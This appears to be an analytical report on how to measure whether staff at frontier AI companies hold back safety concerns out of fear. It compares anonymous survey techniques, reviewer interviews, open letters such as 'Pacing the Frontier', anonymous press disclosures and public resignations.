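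If 60% of 200 people would report anonymously and 42% of another 200 would report under their own name, the gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 28. The recipient has to be the same in both versions. If one version sent the report to a manager and the other to an outside evaluator, people might be more willing to report to whichever they thought more able to stop the launch, and the gap would reflect beliefs about whether reporting works as well as fear. Even with the same recipient, respondents may think that managers take an unsigned report less seriously, in which case the experiment would understate fear.

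More people say they would report a concern than actually do, so a company could run the experiment with a real reporting channel. It could open a channel that strips names from reports, offer it first to a random half of its teams, and count the reports from each half. The channel would have to remove names as promised, and the company could not take away any channel that staff already had. Few people report anything in a given year, so there would be few reports to compare. If 1,000 people with the new channel sent 20 reports and 1,000 people without it sent 10, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 4.3.

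### Randomized response

All of these questions assume that staff will answer honestly. An engineer who is afraid to criticise a launch may also be afraid to tick a box saying that she is afraid. Statisticians have developed several ways to protect her by making each individual answer uninformative while keeping the total informative. The oldest is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one version, 200 staff answer the question "Are you afraid of a penalty for raising a safety concern?" like this:

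1. Each person rolls a die and shows it to nobody.
2. Anyone who rolls a one answers "yes", whatever the truth is.
3. Anyone who rolls a six answers "no", whatever the truth is.
4. Everyone else answers truthfully.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% are truly afraid. The die forces about 33 people to answer "yes". About 133 people answer truthfully, and 40 of those say "yes". The total is about 73 out of 200, or 36.7%. The researcher sees only that total, but knows how often a die lands on each face, and can work backwards. If *y* is the share who answered "yes", the share who are afraid is

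(*y* − 1/6) ÷ (4/6)

which gives (0.367 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 30%.

The die adds noise, so with 200 respondents the standard error is 5.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 500 respondents using dice.

The die method's loss of precision is worth accepting because the method can make answers more honest. If only half of the frightened staff admitted their fear when asked directly, the direct survey would estimate 15%, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 20%. That estimate would look more precise than the die's, but it would be half the true share.

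Randomized response fails when people don't answer as their die roll requires. Someone who is not afraid may be reluctant to say "yes" just because she rolled a one, and someone who is afraid may say "no" to be safe. If 10% of the staff answer "no" whatever they roll, and they are as likely to be afraid as the rest, the estimate falls from 30% to 24.5%.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, nobody answers the sensitive question by itself. The researcher splits the 200 staff at random into two groups of 100 and proceeds as follows:

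1. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams in the past year" and "I have worked on a product launch".
2. The other group sees the same four, plus "I have kept a safety concern to myself because I feared a penalty".
3. Everybody reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.
4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second group's.

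If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the difference of 0.3 means that the fifth statement is true of about 30% of staff. People find this method easier to follow than rolling a die, but the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If each is true of half the staff, independently of the others, the standard error is about 15 points, and the confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 59%. The company would need about 1,700 participants to match the precision of the dice method with 200.

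The totals vary less if people for whom one statement is true tend to be people for whom another is false. Choosing statements this way also makes it rare for all four to be true of the same person, who would reveal that the sensitive statement is true of her too if she answered "five".

### Hard garbling

Hard garbling puts the randomness into the software, so that the employee has nothing to do except answer. With an illustrative garbling rate of 20%, it works like this:

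1. The survey tells everyone that the software will change one in five "no" answers to "yes", at random.
2. Each person answers the question truthfully.
3. The software keeps every "yes" and changes one in five of the "no" answers.
4. It stores only the result, so nobody who reads the data can tell a real "yes" from a garbled one.

If 30% of the 200 staff are afraid, 60 people say "yes" and the software changes about 28 of the 140 "no" answers to "yes", so the recorded share is 44%. To recover the true share, the researcher subtracts the 20% garbling rate and divides by the remaining 80%, which gives (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 30%. The standard error of this estimate is 4.4 percentage points.

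Hard garbling is more precise than the die and protects a "yes" equally well. With either method, a frightened person is five times as likely to have a "yes" recorded as someone who is not frightened. A manager who saw a "yes", and knew that 30% of staff were afraid, would conclude that there was a 68% chance this person was afraid. That is well short of proof but more than double the manager's starting estimate, so a survey should not promise staff that their answers reveal nothing. Hard garbling is more precise because it leaves "no" unprotected, which means a recorded "no" is always a real one. That is acceptable if only a "yes" could get someone into trouble.

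| Method, with 200 staff and 30% afraid | Standard error (points) | What the employee has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3.2 if everyone is honest | That nobody will trace the answer |
| Hard garbling | 4.4 | That the software garbles as promised |
| Randomized response | 5.1 | Her own die |
| List experiment | About 15 | That a total cannot give her away |

Researchers have checked some of these methods against known results. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) surveyed people in Mississippi about how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment, then compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions substantially underestimated the votes against the amendment. List experiments and randomized response both came much closer, and randomized response was the less biased of the two.

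### The experiment in a Bangladeshi garment firm

The best workplace evidence for hard garbling comes from a study of harassment. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh to survey its workers by phone, and randomly varied the survey's design. The sample had 2,245 workers, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. Some workers answered direct questions about their experience of harassment. Others answered under hard garbling, which gave them plausible deniability because a recorded complaint might have come from the software.

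| Type of harassment | Reported under direct questions | Increase with hard garbling | Implied rate with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | About 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | About 14.4% |

A firm using only direct questions would have missed roughly three quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under better protection. That protection increased reports of threatening behaviour much less, which workers were already more willing to mention. One would expect this pattern if garbling works by reducing fear, since workers who kept quiet only because complaining seemed futile would have had no new reason to speak.

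Boudreau and colleagues also tried two gentler changes. Some interviewers spent time building rapport with the worker, which had no significant effect overall. Other surveys did not record the worker's team, which did not significantly increase reporting either and made it impossible to calculate team-level statistics. The surveys that did record teams showed that the problem was not confined to a minority of managers and that victims were often isolated within their teams.

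Relying on promises of anonymity is risky in a survey at an AI company. Leaving out a worker's team makes her harder to identify, but if someone does identify her, her answer is still an accusation. Garbling, which randomly changes some recorded answers, lets her deny having made it. The company would also benefit from team-level results, which could show whether each frightened employee is alone or has teammates who feel the same.

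The experiment cannot show that all the additional reports were true, because deniability also makes false complaints safer. The effect may also differ in size at AI companies. The factory workers feared a supervisor, while well-paid engineers fear for their shares and reputations, and harassment carries a stigma that a worry about a safety test does not.

An AI company could adapt the design by asking a random half of its staff directly and the other half with garbling or dice. If 12% of 200 people asked directly admitted to fear, and the estimate from another 200 asked with dice was 30%, the gap would be 18 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 29. The gap measures how many people are too frightened to admit their fear in an ordinary survey. It would miss people who would admit their fear in a survey but would not tell their manager that a test was too short.

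### Small teams and distrust

Protected methods work poorly in small groups. For a team of six, the standard error of the die method is about 30 points, so the estimate is useless. The method also gives respondents less protection. On average the die forces one of the six to say "yes", so if all six say "yes", their manager can be nearly certain that most of those answers are truthful. A survey should therefore report results only for larger groups, and should not publish breakdowns by team, job and length of service that could identify someone.

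Repeating the survey can also expose people, because the noise averages out if the same engineer rolls the die every month and somebody can link her answers. There is less than a one in a thousand chance that a person who is not afraid would answer "yes" in at least five months out of six. Surveyors can prevent this by having each person roll once and use that result in every round, or by making sure that nobody can link a person's answers across rounds.

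Staff may also doubt the protection. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* includes a report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the information. Employees who have heard about this may assume that their own employer could do the same with an anonymous survey, particularly if it has a comment box and their writing style is recognisable.

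The die has the advantage that the employee can see for herself that it is random. With hard garbling, the software receives her real answer before changing it, and she cannot check what else it stores. An outside organisation could run the survey on its own servers, let staff answer from personal devices, and publish the code, which engineers at an AI company are unusually well qualified to read. Some would still wonder whether the survey was running the published code.

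Researchers can check whether people trust a method by including a mildly embarrassing question whose overall answer the company already knows, such as whether the respondent missed the deadline for security training. If records show that 25% missed it and the dice method gives an estimate of 10%, staff are not following the instructions, and the estimate for fear is probably too low as well. This check is rough because people who admit to missing a deadline may still hide something more serious.

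### Interviews by outside reviewers

A survey can estimate how many people are afraid but can't follow up on what they say. An outside reviewer checking whether a company follows its own safety policy can ask an engineer what happened, who decided, and where to find the test log. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends staff interviews for all but the most basic reviews. It cites research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers.

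*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* predicts that some staff will censor themselves. They may fear retaliation from managers or peers, or doubt that a disclosure would change anything. They may also want to protect their pay. One experiment the paper cites found that groups can be dishonest when their members share a reward. A launch that raises the value of everyone's shares is such a reward. Staff bound by confidentiality agreements may also worry that talking to the reviewer is a breach. The company has a reason to prefer silence too, because a record that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court.

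Several of the paper's remedies require few resources. Management can tell staff in writing what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say, and what it expects them to share. Reviewers can hold private interviews that are credibly anonymous. The suggestion of bonuses for compliance is more doubtful, because if a team loses money when a reviewer finds a failure, its members have one more reason to hide it.

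Anonymity in interviews depends on details that a company could easily get wrong. If the company's liaison chooses the interviewees, the reviewer may meet only contented people, so the reviewer should choose them at random from the full staff list. If only six people know how long a test took, the reviewer should interview all six, because interviewing just one would reveal the source of any finding about it. If a law firm runs the review, legal privilege can keep the findings out of court, but in the United States that privilege normally belongs to the company, which can read what the employee said and decide whether to disclose it.

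Events at OpenAI have made these interviews harder. In late September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later the company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Koch et al. argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. An engineer invited by a reviewer cannot tell whether this criticism is fair or whether the three really broke OpenAI's rules, and may decide it is safest to answer briefly and volunteer nothing.

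A reviewer can check how candid interviews are by running a protected survey first. Suppose the dice survey shows that 30% of staff are afraid, and the reviewer then asks 30 randomly chosen people about fear in private. If the survey is right, the chance that none of the 30 is afraid is less than 1 in 40,000. If nobody mentions fear, the most likely explanation is that the interviewees did not trust the reviewer, and the reviewer should be slow to believe what they said about the safety tests.

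## Named or anonymous: open letters and disclosures to journalists

Staff who distrust a reviewer may still sign an open letter, and some letters let them choose whether to show their names. Everyone who signs agrees with the text, or at least wants to appear to, and thinks signing is worth the trouble. Those who stay anonymous therefore probably do so because they expect repercussions from being named, not because they are unconcerned or think signing is futile.

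Suppose an engineer thinks that adding her name would do extra good, which she values at *v*, and have an expected downside for her of *c*. She signs by name if *v* is greater than *c*. A famous scientist's name may persuade readers, so *v* is large. An unknown engineer may think her name adds almost nothing, and then a mild dislike of publicity is enough for her to withhold it. Anonymity shows that *c* is greater than *v*, but *c* may still be small, and fear of a penalty may be only part of it.

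The anonymous share can also fall as fear grows, because the most frightened people do not sign at all. Anonymous signers usually have to tell the organisers who they are. In an illustrative example, 100 staff at each of two companies agree with a letter:

| | Sign by name | Sign anonymously | Do not sign | Anonymous share of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Company B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 25% |

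If fear explains every missing name, company B has the bigger chilling effect even though its anonymous share is lower. A researcher would need a protected survey to find out how many people agreed in the first place.

### Three letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a letter about their own freedom to speak. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote.

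Four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. The one current employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind, so every current OpenAI employee who signed was anonymous. Fear of the employer is a natural explanation for the gap, because former staff face the public just as current staff do. But the gap could also be due to chance. If the six anonymous signatures had fallen at random among the 13 people, at least four would have come from current staff about 9% of the time.

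An OpenAI spokeswoman replied to the letter that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter contained few specific allegations, and Platformer suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements might be one reason. Counting signatures would not show whether signers had withheld allegations for that reason.

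*We Will Not Be Divided* followed in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow uses that Anthropic had refused, namely domestic mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. In the letter, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that the organisers verified signatures and let signers stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half the signers giving their names.

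These signers opposed something their employers were negotiating. Google had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, though its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later made its own deal with the Pentagon, which Anthropic's chief executive called "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026).

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research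 Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger.

| | *A Right to Warn* | *We Will Not Be Divided* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom signers addressed | AI companies, including their own | Their own leaders | The US government |
| Verification | The letter describes none | Organisers checked signatures | Organisers checked identities |
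| Employers' stance | OpenAI welcomed debate in general terms | Both were negotiating with the Pentagon | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Signers | 13 | Over 450, later nearly 900 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Anonymous share | 46% (80% of current staff) | About half, at 450 signers | 23.5% |

Among current staff, a smaller share signed anonymously when the employer was friendlier to the letter, as one would expect if people hide their names from their employers. But the first figure comes from five people, and the letters also differed in subject, date and size.

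Comparing one company's staff across two letters removes some of those differences. If half of the 450 signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* were anonymous and 400 of them worked at Google, then between 44% and 56% of the Google signers withheld their names, depending on how many of the 50 OpenAI signers did. Five months later, 35% of Google's signers withheld their names on *Pacing the Frontier*, which is below even the bottom of that range. Google's leaders had less reason to object to the second letter, but so did the Pentagon, so some of the earlier anonymity may have come from fear of the government rather than of Google.

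Some letters don't allow this kind of comparison. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter to Amazon's chief executive whose signers were all unnamed, so a reader cannot tell which of them would have been willing to give their names.

### The first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*

In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the public list on the first day. It had 867 named and 267 anonymous entries, all of which gave an employer. The headcounts in this table are LinkedIn figures that Andrew Trask compiled the same day and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

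| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Headcount | Signers as share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24.0% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 17.6% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35.1% | No sound figure | – |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 17.7% | No sound figure | – |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 16.7% | No sound figure | – |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 23.5% | – | – |

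LinkedIn headcounts are approximate, but an error of 10% or 20% would not change the ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's rate is harder to estimate. Trask divided its signers by 10,219 people at "Google / DeepMind", which gives 1.9%, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Dividing by Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees gives 0.1%, but most of those employees do not work on frontier AI.

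Signatures counted as "named" can also be partial names or pseudonyms. At least five people gave only a single name, and one OpenAI employee appears as Roon, an online pseudonym. He said he had signed with his real name and the organisers preferred the pseudonym. A dataset should have a separate category for partial names and pseudonyms.

The gap between Google and OpenAI is about 17 percentage points, too large to attribute to chance. The companies' official stances don't explain the rest of the pattern. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed. Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest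 AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). If an employer's hostility made signers hide their names, Meta's anonymous share should have been unusually high, but it was about the same as OpenAI's.

Meta may resemble company B in the illustration, with only its boldest staff signing at all. Or its staff may not have feared Zuckerberg's reaction, since several senior colleagues had signed. Meta's 62 signers are too few to show which explanation is right. Anthropic's share of anonymous signers, 24%, is surprisingly high given that its chief executive signed. But the letter reached a much larger part of Anthropic's workforce, and probably drew in people who cared less about the subject and saw no point in publicising their names.

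### When staying off the list is the costly choice

Anthropic's official account described the letter as a petition "signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff", so an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her CEO. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the effort. If few signatories of such a letter are anonymous, that shows that staff felt safe endorsing a view their leaders shared, but it is weak evidence that they would feel safe criticising a launch.

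Some people might have signed to avoid looking disloyal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, says a lawyer questioned his loyalty after he did not sign the 2023 letter calling for Sam Altman's return. Employees probably felt much less pressure to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, since about 90% of Anthropic's staff were not on the first-day list. The pressure may still have been strong in a small safety team where every colleague had signed.

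Anonymous signatures are useful evidence because employees can't use them to please a manager. The 128 anonymous signatures from Anthropic are therefore better evidence of sincere agreement than the 405 named ones. The named signatures are better evidence that employees felt safe signing.

In comments on the list, some people went further than their leaders. One Google employee wrote under their own name that they worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. An Anthropic manager called the industry's project "insane and suicidal". A researcher could sort such comments by whether they criticise the writer's own employer, which is riskier than criticising the race in general.

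Three of the OpenAI staff who signed by name were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom the company dismissed about two months later. Nothing suggests that they were dismissed for signing, since 269 other OpenAI staff had signed by name and the company had endorsed the letter. But the list gives a baseline from before the dismissals. If 330 OpenAI staff signed a similar letter now, a rise in the anonymous share from 17.6% to about 24% would be roughly the largest that chance could plausibly explain. The researcher would also have to check how many of the 272 named signers still worked at the company but had not signed again.

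### Whom anonymous signers are hiding from

An employee may hide her name from people other than her employer:

- **The government.** A foreign engineer may fear that criticising the Pentagon could affect her visa.
- **The public.** An OpenAI employee who signed by name expected the letter to annoy "accelerationist followers", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Others may prefer to avoid that argument.
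- **Future employers.** A signer may want to work one day at a company whose leaders dislike the letter.
- **Nobody in particular.** Some people keep their names off the internet as a habit.

An employer's penalty can also be worse for a worker on a visa than for a citizen. Someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

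Organisers could separate these motives with little effort, because they already know who the anonymous signers are. They could let signers choose whether their names are visible to everyone, only to colleagues at the same company, or only to people outside it (although outsiders might pass them on). A signer who fears trolls would accept being named only to colleagues, while one who fears her manager would not. Organisers could also ask each anonymous signer for a reason and publish only the totals.

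There is a little evidence about how future employers treat people who sign by name. Of the seven people who signed *A Right to Warn* by name, three appear by name on the 2026 list. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, had already left OpenAI when they signed the first letter and now work at Anthropic. So a frontier AI company will hire people who have publicly criticised the industry's secrecy, at least if it is a rival that is sympathetic to their views. These two cases don't show how often others were turned away.

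### Private views and mistaken beliefs about colleagues

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real view because of social pressure. People can hide either concern or a lack of it. A worried engineer who praises a rushed test in a meeting is falsifying her preferences, and so is an unworried one who signs a safety letter because his team expects it. Anticipatory self-censorship is narrower because it covers only holding back.

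Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. Each person has a threshold, the number of open dissenters she needs to see before she joins them. In an illustrative example like his, ten worried engineers have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first objects alone and nobody follows. Then one of the two engineers with a threshold of 2 becomes a little bolder, and her threshold falls to 1. She joins, which makes two objectors, enough for the next engineer to join, and so on until nine of the ten are objecting. An outsider counting objectors would see dissent rise ninefold, although only one person's willingness had changed.

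A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group hold a view but believe that most of the others do not. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether correcting such a belief changes behaviour, in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, in Saudi Arabia, where husbands had a large say in whether their wives worked. The experiment went like this:

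1. Groups of about 30 men, many of whom knew one another, answered privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. 87% said yes.
2. Each man guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low.
3. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure.
4. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

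Of the men who learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who did not. When the researchers called back three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 6% and 1% of the other men's wives. The difference in employment was small and not statistically significant.

The men learned only what their neighbours thought about women's work, and some then acted on a view they probably already held. If staff at an AI company similarly underestimate how many colleagues are worried, part of their fear is mistaken, and publishing the actual number could reduce that fear. But staff may already know, as most of the people Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed did.

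### Letters that change what they measure

Organisers of both 2026 letters had this effect in mind. Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quoted a line from the first letter that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge". Common knowledge here means that everyone knows that others are worried, and knows that the others know it too.

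A long list of signatories can reduce an engineer's fear by showing her that colleagues will not think her strange, and by making a penalty less likely, because a company can hardly fire 330 people. It may also make objecting seem less futile, since leaders are more likely to listen to 330 people than to one. A rise in internal objections after a letter would therefore not show whether fear or a sense of futility had been keeping people quiet.

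The Saudi men learned what share of everyone in the room agreed, whereas a letter shows only who signed. If an OpenAI engineer had guessed that a fifth of her colleagues were worried, a letter signed by 3% of them might make her feel more alone. She could not tell which of the other 97% disagreed, had never heard of the letter or were too afraid to sign. A company that wanted to correct mistaken beliefs about how many employees are worried would do better to publish the result of a protected survey. It could share the result with a random half of its teams first and compare how many concerns each half then raised, though news would travel quickly between teams.

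The number of signatures depends partly on earlier signatures. *We Will Not Be Divided* went from just over 200 signers in Axios' first count to more than 450 and, by 10 March, nearly 900. Some later signers may have waited for others to sign first, and some may just have heard of the letter from the news. *Pacing the Frontier* launched with most of its signatures already collected and gained only 90 more in the next day or so, an 8% rise.

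Organisers' records could help explain this growth in signatures. If colleagues' signatures reassure people, they should be more likely to sign soon after someone on their own team does, and some early anonymous signers should later ask to add their names. If publicity matters more, signatures should rise at all companies after each burst of news coverage. Switches from anonymous to named would be stronger evidence of reassurance, because teammates might also sign close together simply because they forward links to one another.

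### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

Some insiders go to a journalist instead. Besides six named cases, including Daniel Kokotajlo's, AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. Of those 16, six were about OpenAI and five about xAI. In April 2025, for instance, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had once found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month test.

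AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing public disclosure", but the comparison is weak. Its six named cases unfolded over many years, and neither the named nor the anonymous cases are a complete record. AIWI has also published no count of anonymous cases for an earlier year, so nobody can tell how much the number rose. A single case can also involve many people, as with an xAI case from September 2025 that drew on more than 30 current and former workers.

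Even a reliable rise could have several causes, including less fear. An engineer who once would have told nobody may now trust a journalist's encrypted phone line enough to use it.

| Cause of a rise in anonymous disclosures | What else should change |
|---|---|
| More fear | Fewer people give their names, and the total number of disclosures may not rise |
| Less fear | People who used to stay silent come forward, and named disclosures hold steady or rise |
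| More worry | Named and anonymous disclosures both rise, and more staff report worries in protected surveys |
| More press interest | Journalists publish more of the tips they receive, while the number of tips stays about the same |

Press interest can change the number of published disclosures even when nothing changes inside the companies. For example, if 40 insiders contact journalists each year, and editors publish one tip in ten in the first year and four in ten in the second, the count rises from 4 to 16. Reporters also look for sources. Axios ended its story about *We Will Not Be Divided* by inviting people at AI labs to get in touch over Signal. News organisations could help by publishing how many AI insiders contact them each year, without saying anything about who they are.

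The disclosures are most useful alongside the letters. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from *Pacing the Frontier*, yet the company accounts for nearly a third of AIWI's anonymous cases. Anyone who judged xAI by the letter alone might conclude that its staff had no worries. The xAI workers who spoke to journalists included people who label training data, and their complaint was about child sexual abuse material, so they may not be people who would sign a letter about automated research. But some xAI staff were clearly worried about something, and they chose to raise it anonymously.

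## What staff say in public when they resign and when they stay

Outsiders cannot follow what happens to anonymous insiders after they describe a problem. People who speak under their own names are easier to follow, and some also describe what happened when they raised concerns at work. Most of these named people resigned publicly, but a few criticised their company or the industry and stayed.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time and more reason to object. The possibility of exit also strengthens voice, since managers have more reason to listen to an engineer who might resign. But if leaving is too easy, the organisation loses its best critics, because the people who care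 most leave first.

An engineer who stays at an AI company because she believes in its mission has a reason to object when the company strays from it, while one who stays only for her unvested shares has a reason to keep quiet. Two companies with equally low turnover could therefore have very different amounts of dissent.

Hirschman also saw that an organization's problems can still affect people after they leave. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town with bad public schools. Similarly, an engineer who quits over the danger of AI still faces that danger if her old colleagues keep building it. People in this position may stay too long because they think the organization would be worse without them. If they do leave, they have good reason to keep objecting from outside.

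### Who resigns in public, and what leaving changes

Anthropic had about 5,600 staff on LinkedIn in July 2026. If 10% left each year, about 560 people would leave annually, but news stories in 2026 have named only a handful who gave a public warning when they resigned. The rest may have had no worries, or worries they did not want to discuss.

Public attention narrows the sample further, because a researcher who works from famous resignations is selecting partly for the public mood at the time. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared three resignation posts with similar warnings. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's, about leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, about leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributed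 Coxon's reach to timing, since the public had turned against data centres by then.

Leaving also changes what a person stands to gain. In the earlier model, an employee speaks when *qB*, the expected good of speaking, is greater than *pC*, the expected penalty, plus *K*, the other costs. Once she has left, managers can no longer dismiss her or shut her out of meetings, so *pC* usually falls. But she may also gain an audience, a job with a campaign group or a flattering explanation for why she left. If *R* stands for these rewards, she speaks when

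*qB* + *R* > *pC* + *K*

Suppose an engineer is not afraid to speak. She values the expected good of speaking at $20,000, but disloyalty to her team would cost her the equivalent of $25,000, so she says nothing. After she leaves, the rewards of speaking are worth $10,000 to her, and she starts to criticise the company. An observer would see silence followed by criticism and might wrongly blame a chilling effect.

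Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 shows how *K* can matter without any penalty. He said at the time that he left so he could speak about AI risk without considering how it affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

Rewards can be large too. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described how Coxon went overnight from obscure researcher to notable critic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported that after another resignation a month later, some internet users wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. The demand was unkind, but a researcher would want the same figures, because someone who has already sold her shares has less to lose by speaking than someone who still holds them.

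### What five leavers say about speaking up inside

Five men who have left since 2024 made statements that bear on speech inside the company. The table lists what each man is known to have done before leaving and the reasons he gave.

| Person | Earlier objection inside | What followed | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, according to AIWI | He says safety-minded staff lost influence | Futility, and a "chilling effect" on publishing |
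| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | He had sometimes disagreed with limits on publishing | The limits grew tighter, but relations stayed friendly | Disagreement, and a wish for more credibility |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI, 2025 | None reported before his farewell message | An executive replied in a memo | Disagreement about the purpose of research |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | None reported | – | Disagreement with the race between companies |
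| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | None reported | – | Futility and disagreement |

Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. That could mean that the communications and lobbying staff rejected papers, which is a restriction and doesn't depend on fear. It could also mean that researchers stopped writing papers they expected to be rejected, which is futility. It would be a chilling effect as defined here only if researchers held back because a paper might harm them.

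OpenAI could distinguish these cases by recording how many papers staff start, submit and withdraw, and how many its reviewers reject. For example, researchers might start 20 papers on AGI risk in one year and submit 15, of which reviewers reject 10. The next year they might start 20 again but submit only 5, with none rejected. As with penalties, counting only rejections would make this look like an improvement. The company would then have to ask staff, preferably in a protected survey, why they abandoned the other 15.

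Kokotajlo also warned of groupthink, which is closer to what Penney calls conformity. He said the majority and people's incentives shape which views staff consider reasonable. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI called rigorous debate about AI risk crucial but did not address publication.

Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how the company and society should prepare for AGI. He left in October 2024 after more than six years, and wrote in a post that the company had placed growing limits on what he could say in published research (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He also accepted that a company needs some limits and said he had helped write OpenAI's. His other reason for leaving was that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. In the model's terms, he expected leaving to raise *q*, his chance of persuading people, regardless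 of its effect on his fear.

His relations with OpenAI make the statement harder to interpret. Sam Altman commented on a draft, and the company offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. A former employee who hopes for that kind of help still has a reason to be polite. Meyer suggested another reason for his departure, that the company had gradually narrowed his job and given parts of it to newer executives.

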